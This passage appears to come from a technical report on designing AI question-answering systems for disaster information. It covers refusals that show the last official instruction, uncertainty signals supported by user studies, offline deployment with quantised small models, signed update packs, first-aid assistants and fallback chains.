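A system that declines to answer can still give the last official instruction, which is useful while the user waits and may be all that is available if the network is down. When Grok falsely reported that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled, a good refusal would have read: "No cancellation has been found. The last official message is the tsunami warning issued at 2:43 pm." A Kauaʻi resident who asked at 11:05 that night whether to go home could have been told: "Officials downgraded the warning to an advisory at 10:38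 pm. No all clear for Kauaʻi's evacuation zones has been found."

The system should decline more often when its refusals show the last instruction, because those refusals are more useful to the user. If showing the instruction lowers the penalty for declining from 10 to 4 when the phones are down, the threshold for answering rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The instruction should appear immediately, before any second attempt or referral.

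## Telling people how far an answer can be trusted

When a system gives the last official instruction along with the time it was issued, the user can judge whether it may be out of date. The time is an uncertainty signal, which is anything on the screen that helps the user decide how far to rely on an answer. A system that answers from bulletins can give at least five kinds of uncertainty signal.

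| Signal | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the source | "Bulletin of 14:10" | Look for a newer one, or for changes since then |
| Authority of the source | "From the county emergency office" | Trust it over a rumour, or contact that office |
| Missing fact | "The bulletin does not mention pets" | Ask about that one point |
| Disagreement | "The county listed the school as open. A resident reported that it was full." | Phone ahead or choose another shelter |
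| The system's chance of error | "70% likely to be right" | Rely on the answer less, if there is an alternative |

If an answer states how old its information is, which office issued it, what is missing or where sources contradict each other, the reader has something specific to check. A percentage shows only how likely the answer is to be wrong. Most experiments have nevertheless studied the chance of error, and none of those described below tested a time stamp. The experiments below used medical, trivia and exam questions, so they are indirect evidence about emergencies.

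### When a system expresses doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but".

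| Group | Same answer as the system | Correct overall | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No access to the system | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear", had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who never saw the system did at least as well as any other group.

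These gains depended on how bad the system was. Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so it did not show which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, it lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 89.2% when the system was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong. If e is the system's error rate, random doubt helps only when

8.4e > 3.7(1 − e),

which means an error rate above about 31%. The estimates are exploratory, but an agency should not release a system that is wrong so often. A better system has to express doubt mainly about its wrong answers. Otherwise the result may resemble a study described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers but no more accurate.

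Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people used a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". Even phrases as similar as "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" had different effects, so an agency should choose a few fixed phrases and test them on residents.

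*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an answer's wording reflects the model's confidence. In the experiments, 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement.

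The researchers then selected the cases where the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's confidence. People were better at judging whether these answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most didn't know enough to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A resident who learns that "Take Station Road" is 60% likely to be right has the same problem, because they can't tell from the number which other road to take.

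More detailed scores may not help either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini with one overall uncertainty score, a score for each reasoning step, highlighting on uncertain words, or no uncertainty information. None of the three displays improved accuracy. Highlighting raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step cut the chance of opening a source link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because some people treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

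### Sources, contradictions and general warnings

Links to sources were more useful in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). The 308 participants saw answers to hard factual questions, with or without an explanation and three links.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
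| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The study used questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why wrong answers were more convincing than right ones when shown without sources or explanations. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, while explanations increased agreement with both. When wrong answers came with sources and an explanation, most of the benefit of the sources disappeared. These results favour a short answer with the relevant passage over a long justification.

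The reply should include the source passage, because 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. Links also raised people's confidence in wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. An office's name could similarly increase trust in an outdated statement.

Visible contradictions also made people more careful. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This comparison relies on only three contradictory explanations,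 and the arithmetic in this example is easier to check than two conflicting reports about a shelter.

The evidence for general warnings is the weakest. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, before and after advice from GPT-4o. A fixed reminder to verify the advice helped people separate good advice from bad on the reasoning questions, but not on the estimates. Each person answered only four questions, so there was little time for people to learn to ignore the repeated warning, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

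Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this field and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and improved error detection in three kinds of task. For an emergency service, such a description might be "Road closures here can be several hours out of date."

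### Probabilities and false alarms in weather warnings

Research on weather forecasts better supports showing probabilities. In an experiment described in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people with a virtual budget decided whether to pay to salt the roads, and lost money if they did not and the roads froze. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only the predicted temperature.

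*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* also reports that people made better decisions and had more trust in forecasts that included uncertainty estimates. Less accurate forecasts made people more reluctant to act, but this effect was smaller when the uncertainty was included. In the medical experiment, however, people's wish to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it expressed doubt in the first person. One likely reason for the difference is that a probability of freezing helps people decide, while the doubt in the medical experiment was unrelated to the system's errors.

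A question-answering system can pass on a forecaster's probability of flooding, which forecasters can check against the weather day after day. There is usually no such record for the system's own confidence in a road instruction. An agency should not show the system's confidence scores as percentages until it has checked their calibration on similar questions.

False alarms are another reason for care. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used the salting task to study how false alarms affect later decisions. They found a significant, moderate "cry wolf" effect among 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. As that title indicates, warnings were more effective when they included a probability.

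Accounts from outside the laboratory suggest that the effect can be stronger. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of the town of Carnation says that after many false alarms she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, and advises agencies to be open with the public to maintain trust. One town's experience does not show how large the effect is elsewhere. It is also hard to compare with the laboratory results, because participants there stood to lose play money, while residents had to decide whether to leave home.

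### What a warning has to contain

Researchers who study public warnings commonly look for five things in a message: its source, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take. Residents may not know which roads are safe or which shelter is open, so an instruction gives them information that a probability does not. This may explain the apparent conflict with the salting research, where recommendations worked no better than plain forecasts and added nothing to uncertainty estimates. Participants in that task had only two options and knew both.

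In October 2026, the environmental news site Grist gave the example of an alert that a New Mexico county had sent residents about flooding on the San Juan River. It began "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, had an AI model from the company EM1 revise the alert.

| Element | Original alert | Revised alert |
|---|---|---|
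| Source | None | San Juan County |
| Hazard | Rising water, breached banks | Rising floodwater |
| Place | None, except the shelter at McGee Park | Blanks for the flooded location and the evacuation area |
| Time | "Now" | "Now" |
| Action | Evacuate | Leave for higher ground, and do not walk or drive through floodwater |
| Further information | None | A blank for the official source of updates |

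Sutton considered the revision far better, but EM1 had used her research to train the model, and Grist does not report a test of either version on residents. The model rightly left blanks for names missing from the original instead of inventing them, but someone has to fill them in before the alert goes out. Neither version gives a clock time, so a system that found the alert three hours later could not determine from the text when "now" was.

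Official labels can also be unclear. During the 2019 wildfires, Australian officials used "Watch and Act", which the government later said had caused "significant confusion". In 2016, one California county called for a "voluntary" evacuation and a neighbouring county called for a "mandatory" one for the same fire. A system that reports both labels should give the area each one covers so that readers can tell which applies to them. A label such as "medium confidence" could be just as confusing if it doesn't come with an action to take.

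Before the mudslide that hit Montecito, California, after the 2017 Thomas Fire, Santa Barbara County told people in its voluntary evacuation zone to "be prepared to leave immediately". Most of them should already have left, but many thought leaving was optional, and others did not want to evacuate twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people. Cautious wording is therefore not always safer, and a system should not turn a clear order to leave into a suggestion because its confidence is low.

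### One answer in three versions

Suppose a resident of Zone B asks at 17:00, "Which way should I leave?" The newest document is still the 14:10 flood bulletin. A bare answer would be:

> Leave by Station Road.

The resident can act on this at once, but can't tell that the instruction is almost three hours old or who gave it. If a neighbour has heard that the road is flooded, the resident can't judge which information is newer.

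The second version adds a general disclaimer:

> Leave by Station Road. This service can make mistakes, so check important information.

A generic warning under an answer about evacuation gives the resident reason to doubt it, but the resident still does not know whether to check the road, the zone or the order to leave, or where to check. The same warning would also appear under answers on other topics, such as sandbags.

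The third version gives the source, time, gap and next step:

> Leave by Station Road. The county gave Zone B this instruction at 14:10. This phone has received nothing newer and cannot confirm that the road is still clear. If there is water on it, turn back and call the county road line.

The resident can still leave immediately, but also knows to watch for water and what to do if the road is flooded. They can compare 14:10 with the time of any other report, and someone in Zone C can see that the instruction is for a different area. The real message should include the phone number. The advice about water is not in the bulletin, so the agency has to approve it in advance, along with an alternative for when the phone lines are down.

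### Delay, stress and blame

One objection to the longer answer is that caveats slow people down. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people took about 23 seconds longer when answers expressed doubt impersonally, but doubt expressed in the first person made no significant difference. In the 2025 experiment, showing sources without an explanation added about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 when it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in time. A delay of half a minute is acceptable for a family packing a car but may be too long for a driver at a junction.

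Doubt can also make people put off a decision. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which students imagined not knowing whether they had passed an exam. They were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew their result, and were willing to pay a small sum to decide later. If residents respond to a caveat by waiting for better information, the caveat could do more harm than the error it warns about. The third version therefore begins with the instruction and applies the doubt to the condition of the road, not to the need to leave.

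Another objection is that people under stress will ignore caveats. None of the studies cited here tested people using a question-answering system in a disaster, so they can't show whether this is true. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of AI advisers run by organisations are rare even in ordinary settings. Calm, paid participants ignored many of the links, and people in danger may well read even less.

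A disclaimer on every answer is especially easy to ignore. If a system is right 95% of the time, nearly all its disclaimers accompany correct answers, and users may learn to skip them. A note about a specific gap appears only when there is one, so it should stay effective for longer, though nobody has shown this for emergency answers.

People can also make poor decisions with good information. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. So even if the third version is good, an agency can't assume that residents will use it well.

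The last objection is that caveats mainly protect the agency from blame. A few participants in the 2024 medical experiment suspected that the system expressed doubt to avoid liability. Any legal protection may be limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case involved an airline, so it does not settle the liability of a public emergency service.

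The objection is strongest against general disclaimers, which leave residents to check answers themselves without making that easier. If an agency knows that its road reports often arrive hours late, the warning "This service can make mistakes" omits the delay, which drivers would find useful to know.

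## Running on limited hardware without a network

When a disaster cuts the network, a question-answering system loses access to large models on remote servers, new bulletins, and staff who could take over a question. The user can no longer check an answer against a website or another service, and advice to call the county road line doesn't help if the phones are also down. If the power fails too, every answer drains a battery that may be hard to recharge.

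Losing the network causes problems that make each other worse. An offline device has to use a smaller model, which makes more mistakes, and nobody is there to correct them. Refusing to answer also does more harm when the user has no other source, so a rule that weighs this harm against the harm of a wrong answer permits answers at lower confidence, just as the answers become less reliable.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, describe five connectivity regimes.

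| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How new documents arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband | On a server, or partly on the device | Continuously |
| C1, edge-assisted | Server within reach | On the device, with the server as a fallback | Through frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | On the device | At scheduled times |
| C3, disconnected | No routine two-way connection | On the device | As signed files through approved channels |
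| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | On the device | By hand, with checks before use |

The regimes describe both how an agency has set up a device and what signal the device has. A flood can move a C1 tablet into C2 within minutes, and the tablet will keep answering. A C0 phone app that loses its signal stops answering unless the agency has already put a model and documents on the phone.

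### Smaller models and lower precision

A language model normally stores each parameter in 16 bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB for the parameters alone. Designers can reduce this by choosing a model with fewer parameters, storing each one at lower precision (quantisation), or both.

In the simplest form of quantisation, a program divides the parameters into groups and rounds each value to the nearest of 2^b evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits. The gap between levels is

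s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1),

where max and min are the highest and lowest values in the group. Suppose a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 0.05 apart, and a value of 0.12 becomes 0.10. With 2 bits there are four levels, 0.25 apart, and the same value becomes 0.20. The program also has to store the range of each group. With groups of 128, this brings a 4-bit copy to 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 3.7 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model.

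Quantizing a model to 4 bits often reduces its accuracy only slightly. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters and usually found losses of 1–4%, though one 4-bit model lost 14% at recognising toxic comments. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports little change at 4 bits on simple true-or-false statements, but a drop of up to 40% in one 2-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B.

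Very small models have less spare capacity. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulated plain rounding on two Qwen3 models and tested them on 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 | 49.5% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
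| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 | 67.5% | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6 | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5 | 65.1% | 18.5% |

The 6-bit copy of the smaller model was as accurate as the 8-bit copy, but it gave a different answer to about one question in six. An agency that compared only the two accuracy figures would miss this. Quantisation methods that compensate for rounding errors would probably lose less accuracy at 4 bits.

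### Effects on confidence and refusals

Quantisation does not seem to make confidence scores consistently better or worse. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models of under 2 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Of 80 changes in calibration error, 11 were larger than chance would readily explain, compared with about four expected by chance, and six of the 11 were improvements. However, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Proskurina and colleagues that found higher calibration error at 4 bits.

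Compression may affect a model's calibration more than its ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Cacioli tested Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5-bit and at 16-bit precision. The AUROC of its confidence, which measures that ability, ranged across four subjects from 0.62 to 0.71 at the lower precision and from 0.64 to 0.68 at the higher. The order of the subjects was the same at both precisions. This comparison covers only one model and one mild degree of compression.

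A smaller model's confidence may be a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right. In Khan and T's test, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 1.7-billion one. Declining the fifth of questions on which the smaller model was least certain raised its accuracy only from 49.6% to 53.7%. Repeating each question with its answer options reordered gave a better signal (0.73 and 0.81), but residents' questions don't come with answer options. Recalibration on held-out questions cut the smaller model's calibration error from 0.181 to 0.032 and added no model runs at answer time.

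Averages can hide large changes in a single model. Abbas and colleagues found the largest rise in calibration error, 0.154, in a model with 135 million parameters answering yes-or-no questions. At 4 bits, its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, although at either precision it could barely tell questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no". Such a shift would change the reply to "Is the shelter open?" even if the bulletins stayed the same.

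Refusals also changed little overall but substantially in some models. Across all eight models, the share of harmless requests refused was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but it rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The models refused because a request looked dangerous, not because the documents lacked an answer, so this is only indirect evidence about abstention.

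More direct evidence comes from compressing the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for every token of the retrieved passages. This cache also has to fit on the device. Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, stored it at 4 bits for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy fell. When an answer stayed correct but the passages' support for it changed, that support weakened in over 90% of cases. The damage was greater with more passages and with irrelevant ones.

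Some methods drop tokens from the cache altogether. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, give an example in which a model was asked who founded a film distributor. The compression removed the founder's name, the remaining text still read well, and the model named someone else. An evacuation bulletin that lost the letter in "Zone B" would cause the same problem.

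When told to abstain if evidence was missing, the model also declined about half of the questions whose evidence remained. After training on examples with and without the necessary evidence, it declined only 6–10% of the questions whose evidence remained, and its invented answers to questions with missing evidence fell from 232 to 7. In those tests, however, the model read shortened text as an ordinary prompt. When Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari compressed the cache itself, as a device would, the best trained version correctly answered only 25% of the questions whose evidence remained, up from 4% without training.

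Quantisation can also degrade the search model. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that quantised search made RAG answers worse, though in a single pipeline. An agency should therefore test the exact compressed version it will install, including the search model.

### A Raspberry Pi without a network

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built a complete RAG system on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory and blocked its software from accessing any network. The collection held 950 passages from 28 of the Wikipedia articles in SQuAD 2.0. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all quantized to 4 bits, on 300 questions. A third of the questions had answers in the collection, a third were unanswerable but on topics the collection covered, and a third were about seven articles left out of it.

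A retrieval-score gate stopped the system from answering when the best passage's similarity to the question was below about 0.50. The gate's AUROC, which measures how reliably answerable questions scored higher than ones the system should decline, was 0.97 for questions outside the collection and 0.68 for unanswerable questions on familiar topics. On questions not used to set the threshold, the gate let through 91% of answerable questions and blocked 88% of those outside the collection, but only 28% of unanswerable questions on familiar topics.

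The gate was most accurate on the outside questions, where it was least needed because all three models already declined at least 91% of them on their own. It could still save time and power, since the search took 0.7 seconds and a device that stopped after the search would avoid running a model for many seconds.

| Model and number of passages | Correct answers | Selective risk, model's own refusals | Selective risk, with output check | Selective risk, with output check and gate | Median time | Energy per question |
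|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three | 27% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 10 s | 77 J |
| 3B, one | 45% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 8 s | 62 J |
| 3B, three | 75% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 22 s | 174 J |
| 3B, five | 52% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 36 s | 286 J |
| 7B, three | 75% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 50 s | 399 J |

The first column of results shows the percentage of answerable questions for which the reply contained the expected text, before the output check and gate were applied. Selective risk is measured on all 300 questions, two thirds of which the system should have declined. It would probably be lower if the document collection answered more of its users' questions.

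The output check turned any reply that contained a citation mark but no text into an explicit refusal. The smallest model produced 90 such empty replies, along with 27 correct and 23 wrong ones. Counting the empty replies as errors gives a risk of 113/140, or 0.81, and counting them as refusals gives 23/50, or 0.46. The check lowers the measured risk without making the remaining answers more reliable, since the user still gets the same 23 wrong answers. It is still worth having because "No answer found" is clearer than an empty reply, and the check removed no correct answers.

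The choice between the two larger models depends on how the replies will be used. Both included the expected answer 75% of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter model took less than half as long as the 7-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model gave the answer in a median of 12 tokens, compared with two for the larger one. Under a stricter measure of word overlap, the 7-billion-parameter model got 74% right and the 3-billion-parameter model 31%. The 7-billion-parameter model was also more reliable once the output check and gate were in place, although the gate reduced its share of correct answers by 7 percentage points.

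Giving the model five passages instead of three reduced correct answers to answerable questions from 75% to 52%, even though the search step had found the right passage for 98% of these questions in both cases. The model declined more answerable questions (31% instead of 13%) and made more errors on those it answered. The extra passages probably distracted it, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. They also made it slower, because reading the prompt took about nine tenths of its time.

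The strongest combination was the largest model with both the output check and the gate, but it still answered 16% of the unanswerable questions on familiar topics. Without the gate, 22 of the 23 replies this model gave to such questions matched the retrieved text, so checking that an answer's words appear in a passage would not help. A separate model that tested whether the passages supported the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUROC 0.50 to 0.64) and added about two seconds.

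Power and queues also limit the system. The board drew about 8 watts throughout, so a 50 watt-hour battery would last roughly six hours, enough for about 1,000 answers from the 3-billion-parameter model with three passages, or 450 from the largest model. The system handled one question at a time, at about 160 questions an hour with the 3-billion-parameter model and 72 with the largest. In a crowded shelter, people could wait so long for the largest model that its better answers would arrive too late.

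The study covers one device, one family of models and encyclopedia text, with 100 questions of each kind. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that develops software in this area, but they have released their data and code.

### Bringing new documents to a disconnected device

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose delivering updates as signed "knowledge packs". Each pack contains documents, a search index and a list of hashes (short codes that reveal any change to a file). The agency builds the pack on its own computers, and the device checks and loads it. The Raspberry Pi took 28.8 minutes to compute the search vectors for all 950 passages, but only about 4.5 milliseconds to check a pack and 2.7 seconds to load it. At the same rate, computing the vectors for a new three-passage bulletin would take about five seconds, so a device could add an urgent bulletin itself and leave the full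 collection to the agency.

Packs also need version checks. A program that checked only signatures and hashes accepted an expired pack and an older pack in place of a newer one. A second program that also required a rising sequence number and a valid expiry date rejected both, and took almost no extra time. The added checks protect against ordinary accidents, such as a volunteer bringing the morning's memory stick to a shelter that already has the afternoon's bulletins. A valid signature does not show that a document's content is true.

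An offline device can't receive extensions to the bulletins it has stored, so the system should not treat their expiry times as final. For example, if a flood warning was due to end at 20:00 and the network failed at 16:30, the system should not delete the warning at 20:00 or announce that it is over. It could reply, "The warning was due to end at 20:00, but officials may have extended it. This device has received no updates since 16:30."

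### Two first-aid assistants on phones

In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) tested a first-aid assistant on a Google Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a 2024 model with about 2 billion parameters, on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers. As with Yasuno's system, the fine-tuning method reduced the resources needed for training but not for answering. The phone took 6.9 seconds to show the first text and 14.9 seconds to finish an answer of about 48 words.

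The model's answers were poor. Salvi and colleagues wrote 41 open questions with reference answers based on the resuscitation guidelines for Australia and New Zealand, and a medical professional reviewed them. Four large language models from other families scored each of the model's answers from 0 to 5. A 5 required a complete procedure that an untrained person could follow alone, and certain dangerous instructions limited the score to 0 or 1. Fine-tuning raised the average from 1.26 to 2.34. Adding a similar training example to each question raised it to 2.51, the highest average, but this gain could be due to chance. The medical professional scored ten answers from that version, which averaged 2.40.

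An 8-bit version scored 2.32, so the low precision was not the problem. Missing knowledge is a more likely cause. For choking, the guidelines call for back blows followed by chest thrusts, but the training answers mentioned chest thrusts once and abdominal thrusts 41 times. When asked about a conscious adult who was choking, the model skipped both steps and advised starting CPR.

Having the model check its own answers for safety brought no clear gain. It compared each answer with a list of dangers and, if it rated the answer unsafe, replaced it with a fixed message to keep the person still, watch their breathing and give no food, drink or medicine. The average score was 2.32 with the check and 2.34 without it. Nine answers were flagged by at least one of the four scoring models in both cases, while the number flagged by all four fell from four to two with the check. A model that has not learned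 when a tourniquet is necessary will probably not rate its answer unsafe for omitting one. The fixed message also could not score above 2, because it does not treat the injury.

*Pocket RAG* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy on physical first aid with Qwen3 0.6B, a model less than a third the size of Gemma 2B. This appears to contradict the Gemma 2B result, but the two evaluations measured different things.

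| | HandsOnAid | Pocket RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 41, open | 200, each with four options |
| A good result requires | A complete and safe procedure | The correct option |
| Origin of the questions | Australian and New Zealand guidelines | A World Health Organization (WHO) manual |
| Where the system finds its facts | Training examples not written to those guidelines | WHO emergency care manuals |
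| Best result | 2.51 out of 5 | 94.5% |
| Speed on a phone | 14.9 s for a full answer | 3.7 s to the first token |

Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than writing a procedure, because guessing is right a quarter of the time and a complete answer is already among the options. Qwen3 0.6B scored 80.5% without any documents. Kang and colleagues compared three search models on the same 200 questions and reported the best result, which probably inflates the score slightly. The system scored 57.0% on encyclopedia questions from SQuAD. The test used for HandsOnAid is closer to an emergency, since someone giving first aid has no list of options.

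Searching the right manual and reranking the results raised Pocket RAG's accuracy from 80.5% to as much as 94.5%, and an agency can update the system by replacing the documents. HandsOnAid keeps most of its knowledge in the model, so a revised guideline would require new training examples and a new model file on every phone. A sensible next test would be to give the HandsOnAid questions to a newer small model that can search the matching guidelines.

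Pocket RAG also degrades in a way users may not notice. Android limits the memory an app can use, and Kang and colleagues designed for a limit of 2 GB. When the app reaches 85% of its memory limit, it cuts the maximum answer length from 1,024 tokens to 256. This prevents a crash, but an answer describing a long procedure could stop before the last step. The app should mark any answer that reaches the token limit as incomplete and show the passage it came from.

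### When to use a slower model

A device with two models has to decide which questions deserve the slower one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterRoute*, studied this with 2,998 questions about drone photographs of disasters, each with five possible answers. A fast model read the photograph once and gave a probability for every option. Another component predicted facts about the scene, such as the severity of the damage and whether roads were passable. The system sent a question to a slower model if any of these conditions held:

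- The fast model's confidence in its best option was low.
- Another option fitted the predicted scene much better.
- The photograph probably did not show enough to answer the question.
- An option outside the top two had enough support to deserve review.

The slower model then compared the two or three leading options and wrote out its reasoning.

| System | Accuracy | Mean time | 95% of answers arrived within | Peak memory |
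|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77.8% | 0.15 s | 0.20 s | 4.4 GiB |
| Slow model alone, with reasoning | 50.5% | 3.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 GiB |
| Both, with routing | 82.4% | 1.2 s | 5.6 s | 8.6 GiB |

The triggers sent 710 questions to the slow model for review, including 615 of the 666 that the fast model had answered wrongly. The slow model corrected only 143 of these and changed four correct answers to wrong ones, so just 33% of the reviewed answers were correct after review. Of the answers that skipped review, 97.8% were correct.

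An emergency system should probably have declined all 710, because a one-in-three chance of being right is below even the 50% limit in the earlier example of a resident with no working phone. It would then have answered 76% of the questions, with a selective risk of about 2%.

Two of the triggers flagged 334 and 294 questions with no false alarms, which is unusual and may not hold for other photographs. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on data-centre graphics cards, so their times do not apply to a phone. Keeping two models in memory would also far exceed a 2 GB limit. For text, a simpler rule may be enough. When Khan and T passed questions from their smaller model to the larger one, the smaller model's ordinary confidence was a better guide to which questions to pass on than either signal that needed an extra run, for the same total amount of data read from memory.

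### A fallback chain

An agency can combine these parts into a chain that runs from a large model down to prewritten answers. The example's time and battery limits are illustrative, and each agency would have to set its own. In the example, the network has been down since 16:30, and the newest bulletin on the phone is from 14:10.

| Service | When the system uses it | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|
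| Large model on a server | The server replies within five seconds | The answer, with its source and time |
| Small model on the device | The server does not reply in time | "No network since 16:30. This answer uses the county's 14:10 bulletin." |
| Plain search | The battery is below 20%, memory is short, the small model takes over 30 seconds, or its answer fails a check | "This phone can only show the bulletin text", followed by the passage and its time |
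| Stored answers | The search finds no passage above its limit, or the index will not open | "No bulletin on this phone answers this. Here is the county's general advice of 3 March", with the emergency number |

The user should not have to wait for one method to fail before the next one starts. The solar telescope system described earlier switches only after three failed calls, which could take 15 seconds. A phone can instead search its own bulletins while it is still trying to reach the server. On the Raspberry Pi, the search took 0.7 seconds and the 3-billion-parameter model took 22 seconds to write an answer. A system with similar speeds could show the best passage almost at once and add the written answer when it was ready. If the battery died in between, the user would already have seen the official text.

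For life-threatening first aid, the device should first show a stored answer that a medical professional has approved, even when the network works. The scoring models in the HandsOnAid test gave the reviewed reference answers full marks, about twice the average of the best system. The device then only has to find the right stored answer. It could still choose the wrong one, so each answer should begin with the situation it covers, such as "Adult choking, conscious", and let the user pick another.

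Each model in the chain needs its own confidence threshold, and each fallback should work without the component that failed. If the search index is damaged, the small model cannot find bulletins either, so the system should go straight to the stored answers instead of letting the model answer from its training alone.

When the network returns, the device should download the new bulletins before it resumes normal service, then check the answers it gave offline against them. If the county closed the school at 16:50 and the phone answered at 17:00 that it was open, the phone should show the user a correction without waiting to be asked again: "At 17:00 this phone told you that the school was open. The county closed it at 16:50."

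## Testing for these failures before release

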